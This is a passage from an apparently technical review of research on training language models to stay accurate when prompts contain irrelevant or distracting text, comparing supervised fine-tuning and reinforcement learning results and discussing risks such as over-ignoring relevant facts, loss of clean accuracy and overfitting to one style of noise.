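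A bigger problem is that the paper's starting scores for Qwen3-4B are inconsistent. In the main results, the untrained model solved 60.0% of the AIME25 mathematics problems with random documents. In the training results, it solved 18.7% before training and 28.8% after training with RARE. The appendix names the same version of the model for both experiments. The trained model's harmonic mean of 44.6 is about equal to the 45.2 reported for the untrained model in the main results. The difference in starting scores may come from the settings used to generate answers, but the gains for Qwen3-4B are hard to trust until someone explains it.

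The DeepSeek model provides better evidence because its starting scores are the same in both sets of results. With hard negatives, RARE raised the model's score from 8.1 to 30.3 on MuSiQue, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. The reported average gain of 306.5% is so large, again, because it uses the harmonic mean. The ordinary mean rose by 58%.

Some of this improvement is probably not due to robustness. On GPQA-Diamond, the trained DeepSeek model scored 38.1 with hard negatives, while the untrained model scored 30.0 without noise. Training must have taught it something besides ignoring distractors, such as more science or a better way of giving its answer. Lee and colleagues also found that training with RARE improved scores on clean tests. The effect on robustness therefore depends on how much the gap between clean and noisy scores narrowed, which a rise in the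 noisy score alone cannot show.

### Why supervised training helped in one case and hurt in the other

The two papers seem to disagree about supervised fine-tuning, but their experiments had little in common.

| | GSM-DC | NoisyInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.2-1B, not a reasoning model | Three reasoning models with 4 to 30 billion parameters |
| Training tasks | One kind of arithmetic problem | Many kinds, from mathematics to conversation |
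| Test tasks | Same kind as in training | Eleven separate datasets |
| Target answers | Exact solutions from the program that wrote the problems | Existing answers, with the helpful reference |
| Effect under noise | 35.9% to 78.0% with hard distractors | Lower in seven of nine comparisons |

Yang and colleagues taught a small model one narrow skill and tested it only on that skill, so they could have missed a loss of other abilities. Lee and colleagues began with models that had already learned to write long chains of thought, and their broad tests were much more likely to reveal such a loss.

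The target answers may matter most. A program can supply every correct step of a GSM-DC solution in a form the model can easily learn. In NoisyInstruct, a reasoning model was trained to imitate answers it might never have written itself. If those answers were shorter than its usual reasoning, it could have learned to stop reasoning too early. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it strengthens some of the model's own attempts.

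Short training texts are a less likely cause, because reinforcement learning improved scores even though its prompts were limited to 4,096 tokens. The limit for supervised fine-tuning examples was higher, at 8,192 tokens, though still shorter than most NoisyBench distractors.

Researchers could test the explanation about target answers by fine-tuning a reasoning model on its own correct solutions to noisy problems. If its scores held up, the earlier losses would be due to the choice of answers and not to supervised fine-tuning in general.

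### Other things a model could learn

*GSM-Noise*, the study of untidy arithmetic problems, also trained models to refine a problem before solving it. It reports gains of 4–13% from supervised fine-tuning and 3–25% from reinforcement learning. As in GSM-DC, supervised training helped on a narrow task. The ranges do not show the typical gain, and the average gain from prompting was just below the range the paper gave for prompting.

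Yoran and colleagues already trained a model on a mixture of useful and useless retrieved passages in 2023, so that it could learn when to use a passage and when to do without it. NoisyInstruct extends this idea to many more tasks with combinations of hints and distractors.

*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to recover from mistakes instead of avoiding them. It starts a model off with flawed partial reasoning from weaker models' failed attempts, then uses reinforcement learning to reward recovery. The researchers control how much faulty reasoning the model receives. They report better results than strong reinforcement-learning baselines on competition mathematics and interactive decision-making, along with more self-correction as training became harder. The noise here is faulty reasoning rather than an irrelevant document, but a model that is better at abandoning a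 bad step could also do better after a distractor has got into its reasoning.

Errors in the training answers are a different problem, and *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) explains why some do more harm than others. In reinforcement learning, a wrong answer in the key can be rewarded only if the model produces it. If the key for the kiwi problem listed 7,000, no attempt would match it and the example would be wasted. The paper calls this kind of wrong label inactive. A label is active if the model does produce the wrong answer, as it might if the key listed 185, which distracted models already give. Training would then reinforce the mistake.

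Active errors are a particular danger in training against distractors, because a distracted judge model tends to approve the same wrong answers that the model it is judging gives. The paper replaces a suspect label with the majority answer from the model's own attempts if that answer is becoming more common and has stayed the same over successive updates. When between 10% and 90% of the labels were wrong, this improved results by an average of 3.6–3.9% on tests similar to the training data and 3.3–4.6% on others. However, if the same distractor misleads the model in most attempts, the majority answer will also be wrong.

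### Ignoring facts that matter

A model trained to ignore noise could learn to ignore too much. If the extra sentences in its training problems never affect the answer, it can score well by ignoring any sentence that looks like an aside. Clean tests will not reveal this behavior if their problems contain nothing that looks like an aside, and the behavior will raise scores on tests with added noise.

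Pairs of questions about the same text can expose the problem. In the kiwi example, Oliver picked 190 kiwis, and five of the ones he picked on Sunday were a bit smaller than average.

| Question | Right answer | Answer if the model ignores the remark about size |
|---|---|---|
| How many kiwis does Oliver have? | 190 | 190 |
| How many are left after he gives away Sunday's smaller ones? | 185 | 190 |

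A model that always ignores the remark gets half the questions right, but it scores zero if a pair counts only when both answers are right. A model that always subtracts the small kiwis would also fail this test.

NoisyBench's three retrieval datasets offer some indirect evidence on whether training teaches models to ignore documents in general, because answering their questions depends on finding information in documents. For Qwen3-4B, the outcome reward lowered the average on these datasets from 58.2 to 53.4 with random documents and from 54.9 to 48.9 with random conversations, even though its average over all eleven datasets rose. This may be because the model began to rely less on its documents. With RARE, the two averages were 57.7 and 57.6, so rewarding a quotation from the right source may have prevented most of the loss. Across all three models and all kinds of noise, RARE raised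 the retrieval scores by 3.3 points on average, which is some evidence that it did not teach the models to ignore documents.

Masking attention heads carries a similar risk because the mask affects useful context as well as noise. Training can at least show a model examples of both, but only if the examples include necessary facts that seem irrelevant at first, such as today's date in the kettle case.

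### Losing clean accuracy

Training can improve noisy accuracy and still make a model worse overall. On GSM-DC problems of familiar length, light noise in training raised noisy accuracy from 35.9% to 64.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 67.3%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on *q*, the share of requests that contain noise:

- trained without distractors: accuracy = 82.0 − 46.1*q*
- trained with light distractors: accuracy = 67.3 − 2.5*q*

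The two are equal when *q* is about 0.34, so light-noise training would be worthwhile only if more than a third of the requests were noisy. Training on hard noise had no such trade-off in this experiment.

To check whether noise training has made a model worse on clean problems, developers can run the same problems before and after training and count the answers that change from right to wrong. An average score can hide these changes. Developers should also test tasks unrelated to the noise training, such as coding or ordinary conversation, where forgetting is most likely to go unnoticed.

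### Learning one artificial style of noise

A program or a language model wrote much of the noise in these experiments, and a model trained on that noise may learn to recognise its style. The GSM-DC distractors all use the same sentence patterns and the same few settings, such as campuses and supermarkets, so a model that handles them perfectly could still be confused by a rambling email.

Lee and colleagues created the hard negatives for NoisyInstruct with the same procedure they used for NoisyBench. To check for overlap, they compared numerical representations of the texts and found an average similarity of 31.4% between the hard negatives in the two sets and 24.1% between the questions. This is good evidence that the training data did not contain the test questions, but weaker evidence that the two sets differ in style, because texts on different subjects can be long-winded in the same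 way.

At least some of the improvement with RARE carried over to distractors from another source. The retrieval datasets provide a partial check of this, since their hard negatives came with the original benchmarks. Scores under these hard negatives rose by 3 points for Qwen3-4B, 14 for the DeepSeek model and 5 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the other eight datasets, the corresponding gains were 10, 16 and 1 points.

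A stricter test would leave one kind of noise out of training and use it only for testing. This could be real search results, long tool logs or remarks written by people. Typing errors need a separate test, because learning to skip an irrelevant document may not help a model read a misspelt word. *DisCal* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals specifically with character-level noise in mathematical problems.

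Training data should also vary the position of the noise. In NoisyBench, the distractor normally comes before the question. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order, random conversations caused the largest drop in performance, apparently because models tended to answer the last message. If the training data always end with the question, a model could learn to focus on the end of the context window and ignore everything before it. Testing the model with the question at the beginning or in the middle would show whether it had learned to recognise noise or only to ignore text in certain positions.
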